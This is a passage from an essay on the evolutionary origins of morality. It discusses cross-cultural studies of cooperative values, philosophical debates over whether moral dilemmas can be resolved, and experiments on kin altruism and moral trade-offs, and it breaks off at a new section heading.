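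Care can make people less fair. In a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues, students listened to an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a drug that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. They could then move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the drug more or had waited longer. Among students asked to stay objective, 33 per cent moved her up, compared with 73 per cent of those asked to imagine her feelings. The second group favoured Sheri somewhat as a parent would favour their own child, at the expense of the other children on the list.

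Batson himself does not derive justice from sympathy. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he suggests that people may have at least two motives besides self-interest and altruism, which are concern for a group's welfare and a wish to uphold principles such as fairness. The theory that morality comes from care also has difficulty explaining rights, since a child's right to food matters most when nobody around her feels tenderness. Self-worth may explain rights better, because the reasons behind it apply to everyone.

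### Seven kinds of cooperation

In an alternative theory, family care is only one of several sources of morality. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, some evolved and some invented by people. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to identify seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, loyalty to a group, returning favours, bravery, respect for superiors, fair division and respect for property.

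Kinship is not enough to explain helping, because unrelated people can also gain by returning favours. Suppose that two unrelated neighbours can help each other repeatedly. Each act of help takes c from the helper and gives b to the other, and after every exchange they have a probability w of meeting again. If each helps as long as the other does, each gains b − c per meeting, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total on average. Someone who exploits such a neighbour gains b at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, so the helper does better if wb is greater than c. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. If b is three times c, for example, helping is better when the chance of another meeting is greater than one in three.

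Other kinds of cooperation limit the damage from conflict. Two animals that fight over food may both be injured, so both may do better if the weaker gives way, or if whoever had the food first keeps it. If they are equally strong and can divide the food, they may settle on equal shares. Curry and colleagues think deference, property rights and fairness are the moral versions of these solutions. They predicted that every society would regard all seven kinds of cooperation as good.

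To test this, they searched an archive of anthropologists' descriptions for passages about ethics in 60 societies, chosen to represent the main regions of the world. Two of them read 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources and recorded whether each presented any of the seven as good or bad. An independent coder who did not know the hypothesis then checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Of the final 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in the Pacific, where one anthropologist reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief feared no one.

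In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies, including the original 60. They drew up a list of words for each value and used a computer to count those words in 9,653 paragraphs containing about 1.6 million words. The family list, for instance, included "clan", "cousinly" and "supermom".

| Value | Favourable passages, read by hand | Societies, read by hand (60) | Societies, read by machine (same 60) | Societies, read by machine (all 256) |
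|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favours | 151 | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery | 101 | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 133 | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fair division | 17 | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect for property | 218 | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The figures for family cover more than parental care. Curry and colleagues counted being a loving mother or a protective father as helping family, along with avenging a relative's death and taking the family's side in a dispute. People in the 13 societies without a favourable passage may still have thought it good to look after their families. The researchers found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so a missing value often means only that nobody wrote it down.

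The nearly unanimous approval is also less surprising than it looks, because coders could count the mere words "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a sign of approval. Fairness was particularly hard to identify. The independent coder included general sharing, while the researchers wanted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and at first their judgements agreed little better than chance. The low figure for fairness is therefore partly a result of the researchers' narrow definition.

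The machine reading is a weak check on the original result. When Alfano and colleagues compared it with the hand coding of the same societies, they found that the computer had marked 579 paragraphs as being about family values, but only 110 correctly. They acknowledge that it overestimates how common the values are, but argue that it probably does so to a similar degree everywhere, so the values are about as common in the other 196 societies as in the first 60. This is reasonable, but it depends on the hand coding being right. For bravery, the two studies did not measure the same thing, because the later one also counted generosity.

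Both studies share the weaknesses of their archive. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a paper on belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, lists several biases in research of this kind, including systematically missing information and samples that do not represent the world's cultures. Still, if societies that condemn helping relatives or returning favours were at all common, an archive covering three centuries and every inhabited region ought to contain one. Alfano and colleagues found some apparent exceptions to the general approval. One anthropologist reported that the !Kung admire healers and attach no value to fighting. Another reported that the Navajo see no obligation to repay a gift, although a third described them as careful to repay every debt.

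Evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation does not show that morality consists of it. In comments published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also care morally about sex and the treatment of the dead. He wrote that people who are outraged that a man has had sex with a pig are hardly upset because the man is a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban also pointed to rules that seem to block cooperation, such as the ban on selling a kidney to a willing buyer.

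Curry and colleagues replied that closer study may connect many of these rules to cooperation, since corpses, for example, can spread disease. The risk is that almost any shared rule will then count as cooperative. The harmful effects of a rule are a less serious problem for their account. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) explains rigidity as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. A rule with no exceptions will sometimes do harm, but it gives people less room to argue for an exception that suits them.

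Bloom also asked why people regard cooperation as a duty and not just as something pleasant, like ice cream. Rats cooperate without any idea of obligation. Bloom's question is as much a problem for cooperation theory as for the theory that morality began with parental care. Both theories explain why people want certain things from one another, but both must add the capacity for normative guidance to explain why people think they owe one another those things.

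### How much the two dispositions explain

In the hand-coded study, 214 of the 961 favourable passages (22 per cent) were about family. These counts reflect what anthropologists chose to record, and a frequent value is not necessarily an important one. They are still a useful check on the claim that morality is mostly parental care applied to more and more people, because property, loyalty and the repayment of debts are too common to be minor additions.

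Self-regard can explain some of the rest. Two people who each want to keep what they have can agree to leave each other's property alone, and if both want the larger slice of a cake, they can agree that one will cut and the other choose. They don't need to care about each other to make these agreements, though people who deal with each other for years often come to care. Because people value themselves, they also resent being cheated, and they can recognise that others may resent it too. A person who repays a favour may still do so simply out of gratitude, without calculating her advantage.

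Care is most useful for explaining concern for people who can offer nothing in return. An abandoned newborn can't repay the nurse who takes him in, and she may never see him again. Curry and colleagues have no obvious category for her concern. If a stranger pulled Mencius's child out of the well, their closest example would fall under bravery, which includes taking risks to help others. Bravery explains why people might admire the rescuer, but not why the child's danger alarmed him.

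Parental care and self-regard are least able to explain impartial duties and rules that protect nobody in particular. A judge who refuses to favour her own son in court acts against both parental care and her own interests. Her community benefits from having judges like her, which helps to explain why it praises them, and she may have learned the standard from it. But she can also argue that the other party's claim is not weakened by the fact that he is not her child. Care and self-regard explain why she and the other party both have something at stake in the case, but not why she thinks his interests should count equally with her son's.

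## Moral dilemmas as conflicts between evolved values

A judge who rules against her own son may feel that she has let him down, even if she is sure her ruling was right. She had a strong moral reason to help him and another to be fair, and she could not do both. One explanation for such dilemmas is that people inherited several motives, which do not always favour the same action. We can call this the conflict thesis. Its narrowest form is that many moral dilemmas are conflicts between parental care and self-regard.

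### What counts as a dilemma

Some philosophers use "moral dilemma" more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces a genuine dilemma if she ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. A conflict in Plato's *Republic* fails the last condition. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. He ought to return it, but protecting people from harm matters more, and he can give it back when his friend recovers. The judge's conflict may be similar, since most people think her duty to be fair overrides any duty to help her son. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, calls a dilemma genuine only if the person acts wrongly whatever she does, so that blame or guilt would be appropriate either way.

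A person who is merely tempted has a moral reason on only one side of the choice. Darwin asked why a man regrets having stolen food when he was hungry. Hunger explains the theft, but unless the man is starving, it gives him no moral reason to take someone else's food. Fear is harder to classify. A parent who hesitates to enter a burning house to save her child may be giving in to temptation, or she may face a dilemma because her own life also matters morally. If Hill is right that people have equal moral standing, the risk of the parent's death is a moral reason not to go in, as well as something she fears.

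Uncertainty can also look like a dilemma. The father who died in the Maryland fire did not know that his child had escaped, and if he had known, he would have had nothing to decide. Philosophers call a conflict epistemic if one requirement is stronger but the person cannot tell which. Everyone accepts that such conflicts exist, but philosophers disagree about whether there are also conflicts in which neither requirement is stronger, so that no further knowledge would help.

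### Whether any dilemma is unresolvable

Kant and John Stuart Mill assumed that an adequate moral theory would leave no genuine dilemmas. Bernard Williams challenged this assumption in 1965, as did Ruth Barcan Marcus in 1980. Greenspan (1983) explains Marcus's view with the case of a doctor whose two patients need her equally. On this view, the doctor's problem is that she ought to save each patient but cannot save both, not that she is unsure which to save.

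Opponents reply that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose the patients are Ana and Ben.

1. The doctor ought to save Ana.
2. She ought to save Ben.
3. She cannot save both.
4. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
5. Anyone who ought to do something can do it.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that the doctor ought to save both patients. Claim 5 then implies that she can save both, which contradicts claim 3. Williams avoided the contradiction by rejecting claim 4, and other defenders of dilemmas rejected claim 5. Their opponents usually keep both principles and deny that the doctor ought to save each patient. They think she ought to save one or the other, and does nothing wrong whichever she chooses. Most people think this way about someone who can rescue only one of two drowning swimmers.

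The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers another argument stronger. Suppose that when people ought to do something, they also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. The doctor ought to save Ben, and saving him involves not saving Ana, so she ought not to save Ana. But she also ought to save Ana, so saving Ana is both required and forbidden. A defender of dilemmas has to either accept that an act can be both or reject the principle about what an act involves, and both options are difficult.

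Marcus argued that a moral code can produce dilemmas and still be consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all its rules. The doctor's code meets this condition because in some possible world Ana and Ben fall ill in different weeks. This defends the code, but it doesn't help the doctor decide what to do today.

Williams and Marcus also appealed to guilt. Nair (2015) sets out the argument in *Moral dilemmas*. Guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have acted differently, and in some hard cases it is appropriate whatever she does, so she does wrong either way. Critics reply that regret would be enough. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain intensely, but she has done nothing wrong. People also feel guilty when they are blameless, as a careful driver might if a boy on a sled slid under his car and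 died.

An evolutionary explanation of guilt strengthens the critics' case. If guilt evolved because it discouraged people from breaking their group's norms, people will probably feel some guilt whenever they break one, even for a good reason, and so guilt is weak evidence of wrongdoing. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) concludes that the main arguments for dilemmas are insufficient and that an adequate moral theory must rule out dilemmas. The conflict thesis can be true whichever side is right, because both agree that strong moral reasons can conflict and that the loss may be terrible either way.

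### A swallow that could remember

Darwin illustrated the conflict between instincts with a swallow that still has chicks in the nest when it is time to migrate. While she is feeding them or keeping them warm, her maternal instinct is probably stronger. But the urge to migrate persists all day, and at a moment when the chicks are out of sight, she flies away and leaves them to die. Darwin wrote that at the end of the journey, when the urge has gone, she would feel an "agony of remorse" if she could not stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger.

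Selection could have made a mother bird's urge to migrate stronger than her urge to stay with her chicks because migrating was more beneficial, though Darwin doubted this. Suppose that staying would give each of four chicks a 10 per cent chance of living to breed, but raise the mother's own risk of death by 30 percentage points. A chick that lives to breed leaves two surviving young on average, and the mother can expect two more herself if she survives. Under the rule for reproductive value, the benefit of staying is 4 × 0.1 × 2, or 0.8, which is multiplied by her relatedness of one half to give 0.4. The cost is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, so selection favours leaving.

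A swallow with a good memory might still feel remorse after leaving her chicks, because she would remember them and could only imagine the ones she might raise next year. Selection can produce a workable compromise between two motives without weakening either, and a reflective animal then feels both. This is the most convincing part of the conflict thesis.

However, the swallow does not face a dilemma. She leaves when the chicks are out of sight, so she never weighs the two courses against each other. To face one, she would have to see, before leaving, that the chicks are a reason to stay and the coming winter is a reason to go. Darwin observed that animals sometimes hesitate between opposed instincts when their young are in danger, but he called a being moral only if it could compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them.

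The English philosopher Mary Midgley used the swallow to explain why people need morality. According to Blumenau's *Ethics and Evolution*, a review of her book *The Ethical Primate*, Midgley contrasted impulses that are briefly very powerful with feelings that are weaker at any one time but last longer and lie deeper in the character. She thought that animals that become conscious of such conflicts want some control over them, and that a moral code is meant to provide it by setting priorities.

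Midgley also denied that all motives come down to one, such as self-preservation. In extracts from *Beast and Man* (1978) on edwardtbabinski.us's page *Mary Midgley quotations*, she argued that living creatures want many different things, and that one obsessed with a single motive would not survive. Intelligence makes conflicts between desires worse by showing people more things to want, but it also helps them choose. Without conflict, she wrote, moral philosophy "could never have arisen".

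This explains well why reflective animals need priorities, but it does not show which priorities are right. A politician who always puts his career before his children also has a priority system. Midgley wanted people to give priority to what they care about most, and the politician may care most about his career. C. S. Lewis made the related argument that a judgement between two instincts cannot itself be one of them. Morality also does not seem to need conflict within a person. If two neighbours each wanted only water from the same well, they would still need rules for sharing it.

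### Self against child

In 1973, soon after the US Supreme Court legalised abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, the American psychologist Carol Gilligan began to interview pregnant women who were considering an abortion. The 29 women ranged in age from their teens to their thirties. Twenty-one chose abortion, four decided to have the baby, one miscarried and three remained undecided. Gilligan wanted to know whether they saw the choice as a moral one and, if so, what they thought the moral problem was.

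An eighteen-year-old said there was no right decision, because she did not want a baby. She had a strong motive but no moral dilemma. Others thought being good meant sacrificing themselves. In a 2014 lecture, *Revisiting “In a Different Voice”*, Gilligan recalls a woman called Nina, who was having an abortion so that her boyfriend could finish law school. When Gilligan asked what Nina herself wanted, Nina looked startled and asked what was wrong with doing something for someone she loved.

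Janet, a 24-year-old Catholic nurse, was pregnant again a few months after the birth of her first child. Her husband was out of work, and her doctor had warned that because she had a curved spine, another pregnancy so soon would leave her disabled. She believed abortion was taking a life. She also did not want to be tied down with two children, and was unsure whether that was selfish. She decided to have an abortion, and thought it was a good decision because she had been honest about all her reasons.

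According to Hrdy, mothers are more likely to give up a baby when births are close together and money is short, and Janet's circumstances are similar. Selection could have shaped both a mother's protectiveness and her reluctance to take on another infant too soon. But explaining how these motives evolved does not establish whether an embryo has the moral standing of a child. Someone who thinks it does not will see less of a conflict here than Janet did.

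Janet wondered whether her own wishes were a legitimate reason, a question about self-worth that self-preservation also does not explain. Gilligan thinks treating selflessness as the highest form of goodness is a mistake, because a woman who leaves herself out of the decision is avoiding responsibility for it. If she is right, Janet's wish not to be tied down was a moral reason and not merely a temptation.

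Most of these cases involve more than a conflict between a woman's interests and those of a possible child. Janet was also thinking about her son and husband, and Nina was putting her boyfriend's career first. Gilligan describes the study as exploratory rather than statistical, so it cannot show how common each way of thinking is. She also stresses that Janet's way of thinking is not limited to women, and that not all women share it.

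### One's own child against other children

Other people's children can also have a claim on a parent. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined two parents who cannot communicate, here called Maya and Tom. Each has a child who faces both a lesser harm and a greater one. Each parent can either save their own child from the lesser harm or save the other's child from the greater. If the lesser harm is two weeks of pain and the greater is three, the results are as follows.

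| | Tom saves his own child | Tom saves Maya's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya saves her own child** | Maya's child: 3 weeks; Tom's child: 3 weeks | Maya's child: 0 weeks; Tom's child: 5 weeks |
| **Maya saves Tom's child** | Maya's child: 5 weeks; Tom's child: 0 weeks | Maya's child: 2 weeks; Tom's child: 2 weeks |

Whatever Tom does, Maya spares her own child two weeks of pain by saving it herself. The same is true of Tom. But if both of them save their own child, each child suffers for three weeks instead of two. Neither Maya nor Tom is being selfish, but their situation has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off.

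Most people believe parents ought to save their own child from a harm rather than a stranger's child from a somewhat greater one. By that standard, Maya clearly ought to save her own child. Parfit objected that if everyone follows this morality successfully, everyone's children may be worse off, which defeats its own aim. He thought it needed revising so that, ideally, Maya and Tom would each save the other's child.

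Two parents are unlikely to find themselves in this position, but Parfit thought that larger groups often do. Suppose that ten fishing families, with one child each, share a declining stock of fish. A family that limits its catch gives up four of its child's meals a month, but leaves enough fish for every child in the village, including its own, to have one more meal. If all ten families limit their catch, every child gains six meals. If only nine do, the tenth family's child gains nine, so a parent who thinks only of their own child will never limit the catch. Parfit proposed that each family ought to limit its catch if it believes that enough others will do the same to make the participating families' children better off than if nobody took part. In this village, at least five families in total would have to take part.

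Hamilton's rule predicts that Maya will save her own child. If she will never meet Tom again, she also cannot expect him to return a favour. The rule does not explain why she might think the greater pain of Tom's child should count in her decision. That judgement could begin with sympathy for children in general, but it also depends on the thought that a week of pain is as bad for one child as for another.

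Parfit did not want parents to be ready to follow his revised morality in every case. Suppose Maya and Tom each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If each saves one of their own, two children live when six could have. Parfit thought a loving parent might find it impossible to let their own child die to save three others, and that it is better on the whole for parents to love their children that much. He defended parental love by its value, so his defence would work equally well if parents had learned that love instead of inheriting it.

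### Child against child

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. Her own survival does not depend on her answer. Parental care gives her an overwhelming reason to save each child, so ranking it above or below her other values does not help her choose.

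Selection might favour a mother who saved her older child, whose reproductive value is probably higher. Yet hardly anyone would think that this made saving the older child the right choice, or that Sophie would wrong the older child by saving the younger.

Those who deny that moral dilemmas can be unresolvable argue that Sophie ought to save one child or the other, since that is the best she can do. That answer seemed natural for the two swimmers, but it is less comfortable here because either choice means handing over her child to be killed, which a mother should never normally do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lisa Tessman holds that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can make up for breaking them. If a mother's duty to each child is like that, Sophie fails morally whatever she does.

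It seems more reasonable to say that the guard does wrong and Sophie does not, since her choice saves a child he would otherwise kill. But she would still feel enormous guilt, and people would find it disturbing if she did not. Parental care explains why losing either child would be unbearable, but it does not fully explain why condemning a child seems so much worse than losing that child to an illness. That also depends on Sophie's understanding of herself as responsible for what she does, which the guard exploits.

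### Family against a wider cause

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces to avenge him and to fight what he saw as evil. But he lived with his mother and was her only consolation. LitCharts' *Existentialism Is a Humanism* adds that his father had abandoned the family to collaborate with the Germans. Sartre thought the student was torn between two kinds of morality. He could stay and almost certainly help his mother, or he could join a cause that mattered to far more people but to which he might contribute nothing.

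The student's concern for his mother probably comes from gratitude and the attachment that keeps young children close to their carers. It is not parental care, since he is the child, and selection for helping kin is a less likely source. He is related to her by one half, but a woman with a grown-up son will probably have few or no more children, so selection would only weakly favour large sacrifices for her unless she could help to raise her grandchildren. Agamemnon, in Aeschylus's play, is a better example of a conflict between parental care and a cause, because he ought to save his daughter and also ought to lead the Greek army to Troy.

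Loyalty to a group and the desire for revenge may also have evolved, which could help explain why the student wanted to fight. Self-preservation gave him a reason to stay at home, where he was probably safer. That might have made his choice harder, since he could have suspected that his concern for his mother was an excuse for cowardice.

Some philosophers think the student was simply uncertain about the consequences. He ought to go if he knew he would help to defeat the Germans, and stay if he knew he would make no difference. Others think his two obligations are equally weighty and that knowing more would not help. In either case, loyalty does not explain why he believed the German cause was unjust, since a German student might have been just as loyal to his country and as worried about his mother.

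### Dilemmas that do not fit

Of these cases, only those of Janet and the other pregnant women come close to setting parental care directly against self-regard. Many ordinary dilemmas involve neither value. Suppose a woman promises to take one friend to hospital and to speak for another at a tribunal, and then both appointments move to the same morning. She has no child to protect and little to lose herself. The practice of keeping promises may have spread because it serves people's interests by helping those who are unrelated to exchange favours. That would explain why she takes both promises seriously, but it would not make the conflict between the promises a conflict between herself and someone else.

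Aquinas and the American philosopher Alan Donagan thought that some dilemmas arise only because of a person's own wrongdoing. This would apply to the woman if she had known from the start that her promises conflicted. Hill replies that a moral theory should still guide what she does from now on. Either way, her problem comes from a scheduling conflict rather than from her evolved nature.

A defence lawyer can face a conflict between loyalty and truth. She has to keep her client's confidences and be candid with the court, and if he lies under oath, she cannot do both. People may have evolved to side with their allies, but she may dislike this client and be loyal to him only because it is her job. Both duties exist only because of the legal system. Evolved motives probably helped people create such institutions, but we need to know the rules of her profession to understand her dilemma.

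Dilemmas within a single value are the most serious difficulty for the conflict thesis. Marcus's doctor wants to save lives, and her only problem is that she has two patients and too little time. Sophie has the same reasons for saving one child as for saving the other. Midgley thought that conflicts arise because people have many different motives, but a reflective animal that cared only about its young would face a dilemma as soon as two of them were in danger in different places. Midgley could correctly reply that the animal has a separate desire to save each one, but then the conflict comes from the number of young and the distance between them, and would exist even if evolution had given the animal only one kind of motive.

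### How much of the thesis survives

The claim that many dilemmas come from conflicts between evolved values is still reasonable if "many" means only that such dilemmas are common. Most people at some time have to choose between their own needs and those of a child or an ageing parent, while few have to decide what to do about a client's perjury. But nobody has counted dilemmas by their source, so there is no good evidence that most of them come from such conflicts. Conflicts between parental care and self-regard account for fewer dilemmas, but these include some of the hardest, such as whether a father should give his daughter a kidney.

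Evolution helps explain why the father cares so much about both his daughter's life and his own, and why he may still feel the pull of whichever he puts second. But his dilemma also depends on moral reasons, which a swallow cannot recognise, and on his circumstances. If a stranger's kidney became available, he would love his daughter and fear surgery as much as before but no longer have to choose.

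## What people judge and do when the two values conflict

Most research on conflicts between parental care and self-regard uses imaginary cases, which volunteers answer in a few minutes without risking anything. A father deciding whether to give his daughter a kidney, by contrast, has weeks to think, and a surgeon can tell him the risks. The volunteers' answers are evidence of what they think is right, or of what they hope they would do. There is less evidence of what people actually do, and much of it comes from experiments with small sacrifices and from records of disasters.

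### The crying baby

One imaginary case seems to set a parent's life against her child's. Soldiers with orders to kill all civilians are searching a house where a mother is hiding in the cellar with her baby and several neighbours. The baby starts to cry, and she covers its mouth. If she keeps her hand there, the baby will suffocate. If she takes it away, the soldiers will hear the crying and kill everyone, including the baby.

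In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of 41 people as they judged this case and others. Some cases were easier, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. According to Innovations Report's *People are of 'two minds' on moral judgments*, the difficult cases produced more activity than the easier ones in brain areas involved in abstract reasoning and cognitive control. Several areas at the front and top of the brain were also more active when people gave utilitarian answers, such as that the mother may smother the baby to save the most lives.

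Greene's explanation, the dual-process theory, is that a fast emotional reaction against killing competes with slower reasoning about the number of lives at stake. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, says its central claim is that the two processes are independent. Brain scans are weak evidence for this independence, because a single process that works harder on harder questions could produce similar brain activity.

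The case is also a poor test of parental care against self-regard, because the baby dies whatever the mother does. Smothering it loses her no offspring and preserves her chance of having other children. People answer slowly and disagree with one another, whereas they would approve at once if they judged the case by its effect on reproduction. This counts against the idea that people work out what is best for their genes, and fits better with a strong aversion to harming one's own baby. Such an aversion would have served ancestral parents well, because they could seldom be certain that a baby was about to die anyway.

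The neighbours also complicate the dilemma, because someone who approves of smothering the baby may be thinking mainly of them. A better test would leave out the neighbours and give the baby some chance of surviving if its mother died.

### Whom people say they would rescue

Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, asked people in the United States and Japan whom they would help. In life-or-death situations, people favoured close relatives over distant ones, the young over the old, the healthy over the sick, and women young enough to have children over women past menopause. For everyday favours, kinship mattered less, and people preferred to help the sick, the poor, and the very young or very old.

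The switch from helping the sick in everyday situations to helping the healthy when lives are at stake is good evidence for an evolutionary explanation. A norm of helping those in greatest need explains the everyday answers, but not why people would leave the sick person to die. Reproductive value explains that choice, but so does a wish to save as many years of life as possible, since a healthy person usually has more years left, and a woman who can still have children is usually younger than one who cannot. That wish does not explain the preference for close kin, but most societies teach people to look after their families first, which could also explain it.

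In *Evolution and the Trolley Problem*, Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues (2010) used a case in which a trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In two studies, with 652 and 956 participants, they varied who was on the side track. People were less willing to divert the trolley if that person was young, a blood relative or their own romantic partner, and the more closely related the person was, the less willing they were.

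Taken literally, Hamilton's rule predicts a more extreme pattern. Saving five unrelated strangers does nothing to pass on a person's genes, while a cousin has a relatedness of one eighth. Someone who followed the rule would therefore save a cousin over any number of strangers, about as readily as they would save a brother. The gradual change suggests that people weigh strangers' lives against their attachment to the relative.

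In *Hamilton vs. Kant*, Robert Kurzban and colleagues asked 1,290 people whether they would kill one person to save five when all six were strangers, all were friends or all were brothers. People were more willing to kill when the six were brothers. Kin selection predicts this, because more brothers survive if one is killed than if five die. But if the rule against killing had evolved to protect relatives, we might expect people to follow it most strictly when the victim is a brother. The result suggests that the wish to help kin and the judgement that killing is wrong are separate, and that the first can override the second.

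Studying cousins helps separate the effects of kin selection from those of social norms, because few people learn a rule about which cousins to prefer. Jeon and Buss (2007), in *Altruism towards cousins*, predicted that people would be most willing to help their mother's sister's children and least willing to help their father's brother's children, because paternity is uncertain. If 2 per cent of supposed fathers are not the biological father, average relatedness to a mother's sister's child stays at about 0.125, but for a father's brother's child it falls to 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.125, or 0.120.

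The participants' answers followed the predicted order, which no obvious norm would produce. But the difference in relatedness is tiny at that rate, and sisters may keep in closer touch than brothers do. Sisters' children would then know each other better, and might help each other for that reason alone.

### Judging those who put a stranger first

People also judge how others settle these conflicts. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) asked participants to rate people who had helped a relative or a stranger. Participants thought better of those who helped a stranger than of those who helped a relative, but the reverse was true when the person could have helped either. They also thought it worse to neglect a relative than to neglect a stranger.

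These answers are consistent if people admire help that goes beyond duty and blame people who fail to do their duty. A woman who drives her brother to hospital has only done her duty. If she drives a stranger there instead and leaves her brother to find a taxi, she has been generous to the stranger but has failed in her duty to her brother.

When the helper's role required impartiality, the preference reversed and participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative. They would probably approve, then, of a judge who ruled against her own son. Kin selection helps explain why the judge is tempted to favour him, but it does not directly explain the participants' judgments in *What We Owe to Family*, because none of their own relatives appeared in the stories. Two other explanations fit the results equally well. Participants may have been applying norms they had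 learned, or they may have been assessing whether each person could be trusted to meet her obligations, which is useful to know about a possible ally.

People's moral judgments can also differ from what they are willing to do. Lee (2020) found that people were less willing to report a brother than a stranger to the police for wrongdoing, even when the facts were too clear for them to persuade themselves that the brother was innocent. Lee suggests that family obligations may be among the values that people refuse to trade off against other values.

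### Whether people can compromise

Greene and another psychologist, Fiery Cushman, had similarly proposed that the reaction against killing works as an absolute demand, so people facing a moral dilemma can switch between extreme answers but never feel that a compromise is right. The trolley problem cannot test this because it offers only extreme answers.

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) argue that ancestral life often rewarded compromise. They imagine a forager who has caught too few fish to feed his children and his sick brother. His neighbour has more but refuses to give him enough. He feels it would be wrong to steal from her and wrong to neglect his brother, and he might decide that taking three of her ten remaining fish is the least bad choice.

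To test whether people think like this, the researchers gave 1,745 participants a dilemma about a war. Country A is certain to defeat country B. If A bombs civilians, B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. In one version, if A bombs nobody, 6 million soldiers will die, about half from each side, but almost no civilians. If A kills 4 million of B's civilians, almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose numbers in between. Each participant answered 21 versions with different numbers, then answered them all again after a change in who had willingly taken part in the war.

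Seventy-one per cent compromised at least once. They also sacrificed more civilians when each civilian death saved more soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues used the average answers to estimate how much weight people gave to civilians, on a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally. The weight was 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

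Guzmán and colleagues were most interested in whether participants' answers were consistent. Suppose a participant chooses to save 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers when she could have saved 6 million soldiers and no civilians. In another version, she chooses to save 5 million soldiers and no civilians when she could have saved 2 million civilians and 2.5 million soldiers. Her choices are inconsistent because she preferred saving 2 million of each to saving 6 million soldiers, but then preferred saving only 5 million soldiers to an option better than 2 million of each.

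Someone who answered all 21 versions at random would typically contradict herself 61 times. Of the participants who compromised, about six in ten never contradicted themselves in a given set of 21. Greene replied that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that this misses the point, because no version of his theory explains why the compromises were so consistent.

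They seem to be right that the reaction against killing is negotiable, at least in this case. The results are weaker evidence for an evolved system that specialises in moral conflicts. Shoppers also weigh price against quality, and a general ability to compare values could handle both tasks. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* raises another doubt, since people rarely face exact numbers of deaths to trade against each other in real life.

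The participants also had no relatives in the war and were not in danger. Leda Cosmides, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that adults have obligations to children, parents, partners and friends, and that partly meeting each obligation would often have promoted fitness better than neglecting one entirely. This is plausible for ordinary conflicts between parental care and self-regard, as when a tired mother helps her son with his homework for an hour and then goes to bed. But nobody in the experiment had to make such a choice, and if Lee is right about family obligations, people may be less willing to compromise over their own children. Some conflicts also don't allow a compromise, such as whether to go into a burning house to save a child.

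### Pain for a relative

Madsen and colleagues wanted to study a sacrifice that people would actually feel. Earlier studies, they pointed out in *Kinship and altruism* (2007), had either looked for correlations or imposed only an imaginary or negligible burden on the helper. They asked volunteers to sit against a wall without a chair, a position that soon makes the thighs hurt, and paid a particular relative more the longer the volunteer held it. BBC News' *Pain all relative, scientists say* (2007) reported 150 participants, including British people and Zulu people from South Africa, and both groups endured more for closer relatives.

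Hamilton's rule makes a more exact prediction if we assume that each extra second earns the relative the same amount, and that the discomfort of each second is proportional to how long the volunteer has been sitting. She should stop when the discomfort of one more second equals its benefit to the relative multiplied by their relatedness. She should therefore last twice as long for a sister as for a niece, and four times as long for a sister as for a cousin.

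The results were less regular. Madsen and colleagues suggested that cultures may differ in how they value kin, or that the task was too crude to detect small differences. The assumption about discomfort could also be wrong. If the pain rises very steeply after a minute or two, even a devoted sister will not last much longer than a cousin would.

This is better evidence for the evolutionary account than answers to trolley problems, because the volunteers actually suffered. The tendency was also similar in two cultures, which makes a purely local custom a less likely explanation. But people in both cultures learn that they owe more to close family, and they usually know their sisters better than their cousins. Comparing adopted and biological siblings who grew up together would help separate these explanations. The pain was also brief, and volunteers could end it by standing up, so the experiment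 is weak evidence of whether they would give a relative a kidney.

### What parents will pay

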